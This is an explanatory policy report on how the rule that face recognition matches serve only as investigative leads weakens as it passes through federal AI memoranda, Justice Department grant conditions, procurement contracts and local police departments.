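# How AI safety requirements weaken between federal policy, grants, contracts and local police

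## The path from federal policy to a local police officer

Police departments in the United States use face recognition software to help identify people in photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, called a probe photo, and the software measures how closely that face resembles each face in a gallery of stored pictures, such as booking photos, then returns a list of candidates. The FBI's gallery, the Interstate Photo System, returns between two and fifty candidates, or twenty if the officer does not choose a number. It always returns candidates, even when the person in the probe photo is not in the gallery.

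A resemblance can mislead, so federal policy, state procedures and vendors' advice share one requirement: a match is only an investigative lead, a hint that starts an inquiry and does not by itself justify an arrest. Detectives need other evidence before they have probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. A requirement is something an agency or company must do, or must not do, when it uses an AI system. This one is short and easy to understand, which makes it a convenient one to trace. On its way from Washington to an arrest it passes through eight bodies:

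1. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes the rules that federal agencies follow when they use AI.
2. The Department of Justice applies those rules to its own investigators, including the FBI, and gives grants to police.
3. A state grant agency receives part of that money and hands some of it on to local departments.
4. The city council accepts the grant, votes the police budget and sometimes passes its own law on surveillance.
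5. The city's purchasing office writes the tender and negotiates the contract for the software.
6. The police department writes a policy for its officers and trains them.
7. The vendor, the company that sells or licenses the system, decides what appears on the screen beside a match.
8. The detective looks at the screen and decides whether to seek an arrest.

Each of the seven handovers needs a transmission mechanism, a legal or practical tool that carries a requirement to the next body, such as a grant condition, a contract clause, a statute or a setting in the product. Real cases often skip a layer. For example, a city that buys software with its own tax revenue doesn't go through the state grant agency, so no federal grant condition applies to the purchase.

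### One rule at three strengths

The Justice Department set out the lead-only rule with the Department of Homeland Security and the White House science office in its *Biometric Technology Report* (December 2024). The rule's force depends on who is searching and whose photos they search.

In December 2023 the Justice Department announced an interim policy for its own staff. Under the policy, face recognition results "alone may not be relied upon as the sole proof of identity", and staff must confirm the identity through other analysis or investigation. The department had still not published the full policy in March 2024, according to Biometric Update's *DOJ says interim facial recognition policy prioritizes First Amendment rights*, so a police chief who wanted to copy it then had only the department's written testimony to work from.

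To search the FBI's photo system, a local department must agree that its officers will not take any action based on the candidate photos alone and will complete training before they search. The FBI audits the state agency that manages each state's connection every three years, and that agency audits its local departments just as often. A department can lose its access for misuse. According to the Department of Justice, the audits confirm that authorized people searched for authorized purposes. They should catch an officer who looked up a neighbor for personal reasons, but it is less clear that they would catch a detective who ran an authorized search and then arrested someone based only on a candidate photo.

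For any other search by a local department, such as a search of a commercial gallery or a county's own booking photos, the three federal agencies offered a best practice that police "should" use the results only as a lead.

### Why Washington cannot simply give the order

Constitutional limits make it hard to turn that "should" into a "must". The Supreme Court's anti-commandeering doctrine bars the federal government from requiring a state to use its own governmental system to carry out federal commands (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The Court extended the doctrine to local officials in 1997, when it struck down a federal requirement that local officers run background checks on handgun buyers. Teaching American History's *Printz v. United States*, an annotated edition of that ruling, notes that Congress may still use its spending power to encourage state and local officials to do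 what it cannot order them to do, within limits that the courts enforce.

There is also a case for this arrangement. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court reasoned that when Congress encourages rather than compels, state officials remain accountable to their own voters. When a city chooses to accept a federal rule, its residents know which officials they can vote out. SCOCAblog's *Applying the Youngstown three-scenario model to federalism conflicts* quotes Supreme Court case law for the rule that the anticommandeering doctrine does not apply when Congress "evenhandedly regulates an activity" that both states and private actors engage in. Congress might therefore be able to pass a statute that binds police and private users of face recognition alike, but a budget office memorandum could not do this.

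### Grants, contracts and persuasion

Federal agencies cannot command local police, so they rely on money, contracts and persuasion. A grant is money for a public purpose. *Grants Process Overview*, from the Justice Department's grant-making arm, the Office of Justice Programs, defines it as a transfer to an eligible recipient for a purpose that a federal statute authorizes, with no substantial involvement by the office while the work goes on. Because the funder is not substantially involved when a department chooses or uses its software, it has to write any requirements into grant conditions, which are terms the recipient accepts in return for the money.

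A formula grant goes to every eligible government in an amount that a statutory formula fixes. The Justice Department's main formula grant for police is the Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant, or JAG. It divides money among the states by population and reported violent crime, gives local governments 40 percent of each state's allocation directly, and requires the state to pass on a share of the rest (James and Bush, *The Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) Program*, Congressional Research Service, 2025). The state's share goes to an agency that the governor designates, called the pass-through agency. A police department that receives money from this agency is a subrecipient.

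The federal government has little discretion over who receives these grants, because applicants don't compete for them. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Federal Non-Competitive Grant Programs* illustrates the state's role. The department's staff help eligible bodies write their applications, then administer and monitor the awards. The paperwork they list is a work plan and financial documents. An agency in that position is well placed to notice misspent money, but whether it notices a missing face recognition policy depends on whether anyone has told it to check for one.

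Funders usually award discretionary grants by competition. A funder can ask applicants how they will test a system and reject those with poor answers, so it has leverage before it pays as well as after. These grants reach only the departments that apply and win.

In a procurement contract, the government buys goods or services for its own use, specifies what it wants, and can reject anything that doesn't match. When the FBI buys a face recognition algorithm, it can write its requirements into the contract. When a city buys one with grant money, the contract is between the city and the vendor, and the federal government is not a party to it. Federal terms apply to the vendor only if the city includes them in that contract.

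Federal agencies otherwise rely on persuasion. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, the part of the Justice Department that runs JAG, helped develop a model face recognition policy in 2017 for state and local agencies that wanted one. In the 2024 biometrics report, the three agencies advised federal grant-makers to require verified accuracy results, including performance across demographic groups, from any state or local body that buys face recognition with federal money. If grant-makers could not require the tests, they were advised to strongly recommend them. This advice was not binding on the grant-makers either.

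### How a requirement erodes

Erosion is the loss of a requirement's scope, wording, checking or consequences as it passes from one body to the next. It happens in six ways, and several can affect the same requirement at once.

- The requirement does not apply to the next body. OMB's 2024 memorandum on AI, M-24-10, set minimum practices for systems that federal agencies use. A city police department could run the same software outside those practices, which is why the biometrics report contained a recommendation to extend them through grants.
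- Somebody loosens the wording. This can happen before a rule leaves Washington. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, looked in 2023 at face recognition training that the FBI had presented as a requirement for staff using one such service. In practice the bureau had only recommended it, and 10 of the 196 staff who used the service had completed it.
- Nobody checks. A JAG recipient that spends the money on face recognition must have a policy and show it to the Justice Department on request. If the department never asks, the policy may be poor or missing and nobody will know. A self-certification, a signed statement of compliance that no one else examines beforehand, leaves the same gap.
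- Breach costs nothing. The FBI can cut a department off from its photo system. A department that ignores a best practice loses nothing by it.
- The task moves to someone whom the requirement does not cover. A rule about searches by one department's officers says nothing about a search that another agency runs for them as a favor.
- The source repeals it. President Biden's 2022 executive order on policing required the biometrics report. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, within weeks of publication, and the Justice Department now keeps the report in its web archive under a warning that it may be outdated.

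Repealing a federal policy does not always remove the requirements on local police. Under the FBI's policy for its photo system, results were still investigative leads only, not probable cause, in early 2026, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up*. That rule is part of the terms of access to a database and did not depend on the executive order.

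### The arithmetic of many steps

Scholars of government have long suspected that policies lose something as they pass through long chains of organizations. In *Implementation*, the political scientists Pressman and Wildavsky (1973) examined a project that the federal Economic Development Administration funded in Oakland, California. The plan was to build an aircraft hangar and terminal and lease the terminal to a private company, which would expand and hire minority workers. The project had money, apparent support from local officials and little open conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened. O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, quotes their diagnosis that the causes "were of a prosaic and everyday character": people had to keep agreements after making them, and many participants each had to give clearance. Pressman and Wildavsky called this the complexity of joint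 action.

Pressman and Wildavsky's argument can be expressed mathematically. If a program needs n independent clearances and each succeeds with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. The lead-only rule passes through eight bodies, so there are seven handovers. If the rule has a 90% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving all seven is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. At 80% per handover, the chance is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements in Oakland. With that many, even a 99% chance of success at each one gives only about a 49% chance that all succeed.

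| Chance of success at each step | Chance over 7 steps | Chance over 70 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.0006 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

For the lead-only rule to have a 90 percent chance of reaching the detective, each of the seven handovers would have to succeed about 98.5 percent of the time. The rule can therefore fail to arrive even if no single body behaves badly. A purchasing officer who forgets a clause one time in ten is doing a fairly good job but still falls short of that rate.

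The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how often a purchasing office drops a face recognition clause. Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* (1989) concluded that the model's probability estimates had no empirical basis and that the model fitted only one special case of how programs get carried out. O'Toole makes a related complaint, that the theory was fitted to a gripping story after the fact.

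The model's weakest assumption is that the steps are independent. A city council that has just read about a wrongful arrest will press its purchasing office and its police chief at the same time, and a state that takes the rule seriously will tend to have local departments that do too. If each of the seven steps had a 0.9 chance of success and all seven succeeded or failed together, the rule's chance of getting through would be 0.9, not 0.48. Real chains probably lie somewhere between. The model also assumes that the rule either survives intact or disappears, although a rule weakened from "must" to "should" still has some effect on a careful detective.

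A step that fails once can succeed later, because departments apply for JAG money repeatedly and each award is another chance to state the condition and ask about it. A step that works with probability 0.8 on each try has a 0.96 probability of working at least once in two independent tries. The probability that all seven steps work is then about 0.75, compared with 0.21 when each step gets one try.

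A later body can also restore a rule that an earlier one dropped. Suppose each body that has the rule passes it on nine times in ten, and a body that never received it adopts it anyway one time in five, because of a state law, a lawsuit or a vendor's manual. If s is the chance that one body has the rule, the chance for the next is 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s). If the federal government is certain to have the rule, the chance is about 0.69 after seven steps and stays above two-thirds however long the chain is. A check on the police department can correct a loss at any earlier step, but a check on the state grant agency can't restore a clause that the city later leaves out.

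Some of this repair is already happening. A fusion center is a state office that pools intelligence for police agencies, and Indiana's runs face searches for other departments. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Privacy Policy* (2022) requires staff to state, with any identification they send out, that it is only an investigative lead and not a positive identification. In Police Magazine's *Should I immediately make an arrest when I get a match?*, the vendor Vigilant Solutions answered no. It recommended that three to five colleagues check the likeness, and it left the agency to establish probable cause by other means. Neither warning depends on a federal grant, and Indiana's arrives with the match. Detectives can still ignore both, and wrongful arrests after mistaken matches show that some have acted on too little evidence.

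## Federal AI rules and the grants they leave out

OMB has twice written government-wide rules for how federal agencies use AI. The Biden administration issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). Both memoranda impose detailed duties on the FBI when it uses face recognition, but neither imposes any on a city police department, even one that bought its software with federal money.

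### The minimum practices

The strictest part of M-25-21 concerns high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on such things as people's civil rights, privacy, safety or access to government services. An agency that uses high-impact AI must:

1. Test the system before using it, under conditions that reflect the real world. If the vendor won't share its code or data, the agency has to run its own queries and study the results, or give the vendor test data.
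2. Write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its costs and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the system for declining performance and for effects that may violate privacy or civil rights law.
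4. Train the people who operate it to interpret its output.
5. Keep humans in charge to a degree that suits the use, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

OMB gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they followed these practices. An agency must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

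OMB presumes that many law enforcement uses of AI are high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. These include face recognition and other biometric identification, identification of suspects, crime forecasting, risk assessments of individuals, tracking of vehicles over time in public places, social media monitoring and weapon detection. The list would cover software that searches body camera footage for faces or weapons, but it does not cover a camera that only records video.

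An agency that follows the lead-only rule and always finds other evidence before an arrest could argue that a face recognition match is never a "principal basis" for anything it does, and that it therefore need not test how often the software is wrong. M-25-21 gives this argument some support, since OMB noted that AI can play a part in a listed activity without being a principal basis for the outcome. But OMB also wrote that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that the Department of Homeland Security avoids the high-impact label for some tools by pointing to human review, and she calls this defense a fallacy. Human review does lower the risk of a mistake, but when a reviewer looks only at candidates that the software picked, most of the choice has already been made.

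The high-impact label also affects how much the public can find out. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to report every high-impact use individually in their annual inventories, but allowed them to just certify that they used certain common commercial products.

M-24-10 was stricter than M-25-21 where AI affected people's rights. Agencies had to test whether a system's accuracy differed across demographic groups, notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, and let people choose a human alternative where practicable, though not in criminal investigations. *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) lists these among the requirements that M-25-21 lacks. OMB also loosened control over exemptions. In 2024 only an agency's chief AI officer could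 decide that a use presumed to be covered was not, and the officer had to tell OMB within 30 days. Now another official can make that decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the paperwork if it asks.

An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a specific system after finding, in writing, that following it would increase overall risks or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver annually, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. OMB added the annual certification and the publication requirement in 2024, after commenters complained that chief AI officers would have too much discretion, according to its reply to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Limited pilot programs are exempt from the practices if the chief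 AI officer certifies them.

Some commenters wanted OMB to prohibit predictive policing and emotion recognition outright. OMB declined, saying agencies should manage the risks of AI while keeping its benefits.

### How the Justice and Homeland Security departments met the deadline

When the AI risk management deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Justice and Homeland Security departments, the two whose work is closest to ordinary policing, were among those that had posted no updated inventory.

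The Justice Department listed 315 AI uses for 2025 and labeled 114 of them high-impact, according to FedScoop. The department's *AI Inventory* had 241 entries a year earlier. Nine of the high-impact uses were the FBI's, including face recognition, biometric matching across large datasets and automatic vehicle identification, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. The FBI therefore had not used the "principal basis" argument to keep face recognition off the list. However, it had not completed an impact assessment for any of the nine and was still working on fail-safes and continuous monitoring, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

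The FBI had not missed the deadline at that point because, as Biometric Update explained, agencies could keep running high-impact systems during the 365 days. After April 3 it had to finish the work, obtain waivers or stop using the systems. The department had not published an updated inventory when FedScoop checked, so outsiders could not tell which the FBI had done. The inventory may also have omitted some uses, because the department withheld some information from it, citing legal restrictions on sharing.

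Law enforcement was the Department of Homeland Security's most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). One tool the department labeled high-impact is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph a person and search for a biometric match. FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was already using the app in the field in January 2026, although it had not finished the impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. The department posted its updated inventory in July, more than three months late (FedScoop, 2026). A partial government shutdown had restricted its operations for more than 50 days when the deadline arrived. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organization, told FedScoop that he did not accept the shutdown as an excuse because everyone had known the date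 for a year.

Reviewers disagree about the quality of what Homeland Security published. GAO found in February that the department's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded that the department and ICE had not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. The reviewers may disagree partly because they were looking for different things, since an agency can supply all the required information and still leave readers with little idea of how well an enforcement tool works.

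Homeland Security updated its AI directive in October 2026, and the new version lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including the bans on certain uses of AI (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). A waiver should not cancel OMB's minimum practices, which apply to the department anyway. But OMB's memo M-25-21 has no list of banned uses, so if the officer waives one of the department's bans, no OMB rule replaces it.

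Elsewhere the deadline had some effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department had one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Agencies more often reclassified systems. The Energy Department relabeled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Neither change looks outrageous, but relabeling a system exempts it from all seven practices, whereas a waiver exempts it only from those listed in the waiver.

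OMB has not committed to any particular penalty for agencies that miss its deadlines. In 2023, commenters on the draft of M-24-10 suggested that OMB make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB answered in March 2024 that it had several ways of overseeing agencies and saw no need to bind itself in advance.

### The same software, bought by a city

In a footnote to M-24-10, OMB told agencies that they did not have to include the minimum practices in their criteria for federal financial assistance, which includes grants, but encouraged them to consider it. Commenters had asked OMB to extend the practices to state and local governments through funding conditions. OMB refused, saying that the two statutes and the executive order behind the memorandum concerned agencies' own use of AI.

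That is a reasonable reading of the statutes, but the administration did not treat grants as off limits everywhere. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, point out that a parallel policy on biosecurity, which came from the same executive order, did attach risk controls to grant funding. (Bateyko had a stake in the debate: he was a co-author of the Center for Democracy & Technology's comments, which asked OMB to cover grants.)

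M-25-21 applies to AI that agencies, or others acting on their behalf, develop, use or acquire. A city police department fighting crime in its own city is not acting on behalf of the Justice Department, even if the Justice Department paid for the software. OMB also dropped the encouragement it gave grant-makers in 2024.

Suppose the FBI and a city license the same face recognition program. Under M-25-21, the FBI must test the program, assess its impact, monitor it and stop using it if it can't meet the requirements. The city has none of these duties under the memo. At most, the federal government may require the city to have a written policy if it pays for the program with JAG money.

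The 2024 encouragement had little visible effect while it lasted. Bateyko and Levy read 22 agencies' plans for complying with OMB's guidance and found that only two mentioned grants, both in passing. They also found one grant notice that seemed to follow OMB's suggestion. In January 2025 the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, required applicants who wanted to evaluate AI in criminal justice to identify risks to safety and rights, in wording that resembled M-24-10.

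### What 40,514 grant notices required

Individual grant programs could still have filled the gap with their own rules. Bateyko and Levy checked whether they had by studying notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs), the documents in which agencies announce grants, describe who may apply, explain how they will judge applications and list any restrictions. The notices matter because agencies can rarely add rules once funding has begun.

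The researchers downloaded notices that agencies posted on Grants.gov, the federal government's central grants website, between 2009 and 2024. They excluded defense and intelligence agencies and ended up with 40,514 complete documents. They searched these for thirteen terms from OMB's definitions of AI, such as "machine learning" and "generative AI", and got 633 hits. After reading the hits and discarding irrelevant ones, such as a stray mention in a boilerplate appendix, they had 407 notices in which AI played a real part. They sorted these by AI's role in the program.

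| Role of AI in the program | Notices |
|---|---|
| Subject of research | 124 |
| Suggested tool for reaching the program's goals | 109 |
| Subject of education or job training | 108 |
| Main product or outcome | 60 |
| Reason to work with private companies | 6 |

In 109 notices, agencies merely suggested AI. In one of these, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed using machine learning to identify tenants at risk of eviction. Bateyko and Levy reason that an agency is more likely to anticipate problems when it funds AI directly than when it recommends AI in passing.

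Of the 407 notices, 25 concerned settings similar to those OMB treats as high-impact because of their effects on people's rights. In 2016, for example, the National Institute of Justice sought projects that would predict which people on probation or parole were likely to reoffend, so that someone could intervene. A notice rarely has enough detail to show whether a project would meet OMB's definition, and Bateyko and Levy claim only that the 25 deserve a closer look.

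Nine notices, about 2 percent of the 407, set explicit conditions on AI. Some required disclosure, as when the Energy Department asked applicants in 2024 to describe their AI methods and name the people responsible. Others restricted AI. The Library of Congress barred grantees from producing educational materials with generative AI, and the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" in a program on water pollution. A State Department office first discouraged AI projects, then prohibited them unless they had a clear human rights purpose. The condition closest to OMB's minimum practices came from the National Institute of Justice, which in 2018 required developers of tools against human trafficking to hand over their prototypes for outside auditing.

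The study covers only discretionary grants, which excludes JAG. Agencies don't have to upload the full text of their notices to Grants.gov, and many only link to it. The data include nothing from the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health, both major funders of research. The search terms also omit "facial recognition" and "predictive policing", so the 633 notices would not include an offer of money for face recognition cameras that used none of the thirteen terms. Bateyko and Levy counted a condition only if the agency tied it to AI, so they left out general data management rules that might also have constrained an AI project.

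These limits make the count of 407 too low, as Bateyko and Levy acknowledge. They also make the 2 percent figure rough, since the missing notices could contain conditions. But the proportion would have to be many times higher to change the overall conclusion.

### Cameras in public housing

The Department of Housing and Urban Development gave public housing officials crime-reduction grants, which they could spend on security cameras, among other things. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that some officials used face recognition to track tenants and searched recordings for lease violations that could justify evictions.

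Members of Congress demanded that the department step in. It found that the officials had broken no rules, because the grant program had not prohibited face recognition or the use of the cameras for other purposes. After the criticism, the department banned automated surveillance in future grants.

The later ban shows that a grant-maker can restrict AI when it wants to, with little paperwork. But the ban came late and covered only future grants, so it did nothing about cameras that housing officials already had. The government's spending records would not have given early warning either. Bateyko and Levy found no mention of cameras or face recognition in the records for these grants. The records for grants in general aren't much better. Bateyko and Levy checked the federal spending entries for 55 AI-related program listings in fiscal year 2024 and found AI terms in only 36.

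### When the federal government is the buyer

OMB has more control over contracts. In April 2025 it issued M-25-22, a companion memorandum on buying AI. According to Lee and colleagues, who practice government contracts law, agencies must make sure their contracts comply with the minimum practices for high-impact AI and must permanently bar vendors from training commercially available AI on non-public agency data without consent. Agencies should also get documentation that lets them track how well the system performs, and avoid terms that would make it hard to change vendors later.

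M-25-22 replaced a Biden-era purchasing memorandum, M-24-18, which also required contract terms to protect government data. The new memorandum excludes AI embedded in common commercial products with substantial other uses, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally while doing other work.

AI requirements may also fail to reach subcontractors. Police software often contains a matching algorithm made by another company, but the agency has a contract only with the company that sells the finished product. An AI term applies to the algorithm's maker if it is a flow-down clause, which the contractor must repeat in its own subcontracts. None of the terms that Lee and colleagues describe is a flow-down requirement, so the agency drafting the contract has to add one.

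OMB also directed the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to publish buying guides and set up an online repository where agencies could share standard AI clauses. These could save contracting officers a lot of work, but a shared clause binds no one until an officer copies it into a contract.

M-25-22 does not apply when a city buys software with a federal grant. The city may still benefit from it, for example if a vendor is willing to share accuracy tests it has already prepared for the FBI. Otherwise, the city depends on what its purchasing office can negotiate.

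### The case for leaving grants alone

One good argument against extending the minimum practices to everyone who receives federal money is that agencies may lack the authority to do so. Critics of grant conditions say agencies overstep when they impose requirements that Congress did not write into the law. Defenders reply that Congress delegates the details to agencies on purpose.

The argument from burden seems stronger. Bateyko and Levy cite testimony from a congressional hearing on transportation grants that certifying compliance can delay or exclude applicants. Even the Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, which calls for more AI oversight in competitive grants, accepts that burdensome restrictions could deter qualified applicants. The FBI's record supports this worry. Ten months into OMB's compliance period, it had not finished any of its nine impact assessments,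 even though federal agencies had been working on similar requirements since 2024. A police department with twelve officers is unlikely to have anyone who could write an assessment, let alone an independent colleague to review it.

Funders also have limited capacity to check whether recipients meet grant conditions. Grant audits tend to look for fraud and financial errors, and the officials who enforce conditions on police grants already have too many recipients to watch. If nobody checks a condition, careless applicants can sign the form without complying, and only careful applicants spend time on it. Many projects also use AI so little that extra oversight would be wasted effort.

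Cities won't necessarily work out good rules if the federal government leaves them alone. The legal scholar Catherine Crump studied Justice and Homeland Security grants that helped police buy surveillance equipment. She found that the departments offered money without guidance on appropriate use, and that local officials were unsure who was responsible for oversight and failed to write comprehensive plans for the data.

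The Federation of American Scientists proposes lighter measures. Applicants would disclose plans to use AI, with more detail for high-risk uses and little or none for routine ones. OMB could also add a pre-award AI risk assessment to the Uniform Guidance, its general rules for federal grants, so that grant-makers would not each have to design one. If the extra scrutiny applied only to settings that affect people's rights, it would have covered 25 of Bateyko and Levy's 407 notices, or about 6 percent, plus however many face recognition grants their search terms missed.

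## The face recognition condition in a federal police grant

JAG, which Bateyko and Levy's study did not cover, does have a rule about face recognition. It is condition 50 of the 65 that Massachusetts accepted with its fiscal 2023 money, as listed in the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *BJA FY23 Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance (JAG) Program Federal Grant Conditions*.

Under condition 50, a recipient can spend the grant on face recognition only if it has "policies and procedures in place" to ensure that it will use the technology "in an appropriate and responsible manner". The use must promote public safety, protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and comply with the law, including the First and Fourth Amendments. The only other term is that a recipient that spends the money on face recognition must make its policies available to the Justice Department on request.

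### What a department could do and still comply

Suppose a police department writes a one-page policy that tells officers to use face recognition lawfully and with respect for privacy but never mentions arrests, and then licenses a program. The department could plausibly claim that it has met condition 50. A strict reader could answer that a policy doesn't ensure respect for the Fourth Amendment if it lets a detective seek an arrest on a match alone. That seems a fair reading of "ensure", but the bureau did not write the lead-only rule into the condition. A grant officer who wanted to reject the policy would therefore have to argue from the Constitution instead of pointing to a listed requirement.

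The bureau did not require anyone to test the software's accuracy or to train the people who use it to compare faces. The award does require training for others. The people who manage the grant's finances must complete a course within 120 days, and the Office of Justice Programs warns that it will freeze the money immediately if they don't. Officers on a task force that the grant pays for must finish a free online course within the same 120 days.

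Every police agency that receives JAG money must report each quarter on its officers' training in the use of force, racial and ethnic bias, de-escalation and engagement with the public, but it does not have to report how many face searches it ran or how many arrests followed.

Condition 50 does not require the Justice Department to ask for a policy. The same award contains a stronger tool, a withholding condition, which blocks access to the money until the recipient proves it has taken a required step. Massachusetts could not spend or draw any of its award until it had submitted certifications from its chief executive and the Office of Justice Programs had formally lifted the condition. Because of environmental law, recipients must also contact the bureau before they commit money to new construction, but they do not have to do so before buying face recognition.

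It is also unclear whose policy would satisfy the condition. Massachusetts is the "recipient" of this award, and a town police department is a subrecipient. More than twenty of the 65 conditions cover subrecipients "at any tier", on subjects from lobbying to breaches of personal data, but condition 50 mentions only the recipient. Read literally, it would allow a town to buy face recognition as long as the state grant agency had a policy, even if that agency never ran a search itself.

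Condition 35 fixes much of this by requiring the state to monitor its subawards and include "the applicable conditions of this award" in each one. A state that does this carefully will pass condition 50 on to the town. But someone at the state agency has to decide that condition 50 applies and determine who the "recipient" is in the subaward.

The Bureau of Justice Assistance warns that if a recipient breaks any condition, including this one, the Office of Justice Programs may withhold money, refuse to cover a cost, or suspend or end the award. It also warns that a materially false statement can lead to prosecution. The Justice Department reserved the right not to enforce a condition in special circumstances, which it would announce on a web page.

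Other conditions in the award may apply to face recognition software. Recipients and subrecipients that handle personal information need written procedures for reporting a data breach within 24 hours. If the Office of Justice Programs decides that the federal rules on criminal intelligence systems apply, it may audit the system, and a violation can lead to a fine that the recipient can't pay with federal money. These rules protect the data but would do little for someone police arrested because the software picked the wrong face.

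### How the bureau treats other police purchases

The bureau wrote tighter terms for several other things that police pay for with the same grant.

An agency needs a written "mandatory wear" policy for its uniformed officers before it can buy body armor. The recipient must submit a signed certification that each agency receiving armor has such a policy, and must keep signed certifications on file for its subrecipients. The armor must meet the National Institute of Justice's standards and appear on the institute's list of compliant models.

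If the grant pays to test DNA evidence, a government laboratory must upload the eligible profiles to CODIS, the FBI's national DNA database. The grant will not pay for DNA equipment unless CODIS can accept the resulting profiles.

Grant recipients who pay for forensic genealogy, which means finding a suspect through relatives' DNA, must follow a named Justice Department policy and report the figures it lists. The bureau banned recipients and subrecipients at any tier from spending grant money on drones.

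| Purchase | Proof demanded | Who checks | Consequence, besides the general penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Policies, shown on request | The Justice Department, if it asks | No spending without policies |
| Body armor | Signed certification of a mandatory-wear policy; a model on the federal list | The recipient, for its subrecipients; federal standards settle which models qualify | No armor money until the policy is in force |
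| DNA testing | Eligible profiles uploaded to CODIS | The government laboratory that uploads them | No money for equipment that CODIS can't use |
| Forensic genealogy | Compliance with a named policy; reported figures | The bureau, which receives the figures | None |
| Drones | None, since the grant can't pay for them | Anyone who reads the invoices | Any spending is a breach |

The bureau wrote more detailed requirements for another use of JAG money, extreme risk protection programs, which let courts temporarily take guns from people they judge dangerous. A funded program must offer, among other things, notice, an in-person hearing, an unbiased adjudicator, the right to see opposing evidence and a heightened standard of proof. Condition 50 has no comparable requirements.

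Some of the difference has an innocent explanation. Body armor has an established federal test, and DNA profiles have a national database with its own entry rules. For genealogy, the bureau could cite the department's published interim policy. It had no similar policy to cite for face recognition in fiscal 2023, because the department announced its interim policy on that technology only after the fiscal year had ended.

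The tighter conditions are also weaker than they look. The armor certification shows only that a policy exists, and the bureau said it had no requirements for that policy beyond mandatory wear. The genealogy condition refers only to "recipients", so it has the same gap as condition 50.

Condition 50 also has advantages. A city can keep a strict policy it already has, or go further than Washington would. Departments use the software differently, and a federal text written in 2022 or 2023 could have locked in poor rules. The wording also gives police chiefs a reason to write a policy before buying, which some would not otherwise have done. These are decent arguments for leaving the details to departments, but much weaker ones for letting a department buy the software before anyone outside it has seen the policy.

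### The executive order and its repeal

Condition 50 does not name the order or law behind it, but the award's first condition cites Executive Order 14074, the policing order that President Biden signed in May 2022, as the basis for banning some equipment purchases and requiring controls on others. Subrecipients at any tier have to put those controls in place before they spend the money.

The order is also a plausible source for the face recognition condition, but the dates leave some doubt. The North Carolina Governor's Crime Commission's *Edward Byrne JAG Grant Special Conditions* combines the federal terms for fiscal 2022 through 2024 and labels many of the terms that began partway through that period. The equipment condition is labeled "Beginning FY 2023", but the face recognition condition has no label, which suggests that it was already in the 2022 terms. If so, the bureau wrote it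 before the order or within months after it.

The bureau could have improved the condition in fiscal 2024, when the department had its own interim policy. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *BJA FY24 Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance (JAG) Program Federal Grant Conditions*, again for Massachusetts, repeats the 2023 wording exactly, now as condition 48. In November 2024 the Office of Justice Programs (2024) sent Pennsylvania the same text with an award of $6,235,447. Eleven months earlier, the department had told its own staff not to rely on a match alone, but the grant still included no such instruction for police who used the money to buy the software.

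The bureau did change other terms that year. It added a condition on body cameras that applies to whichever agency receives them, so a town's police can't rely on the state's policy. It also loosened the body armor rule, so that recipients no longer had to certify that they had a mandatory-wear policy and were only "strongly encouraged" to have one. A grant condition can weaken in a single year without a vote in Congress, even on a subject as uncontroversial as officers wearing vests.

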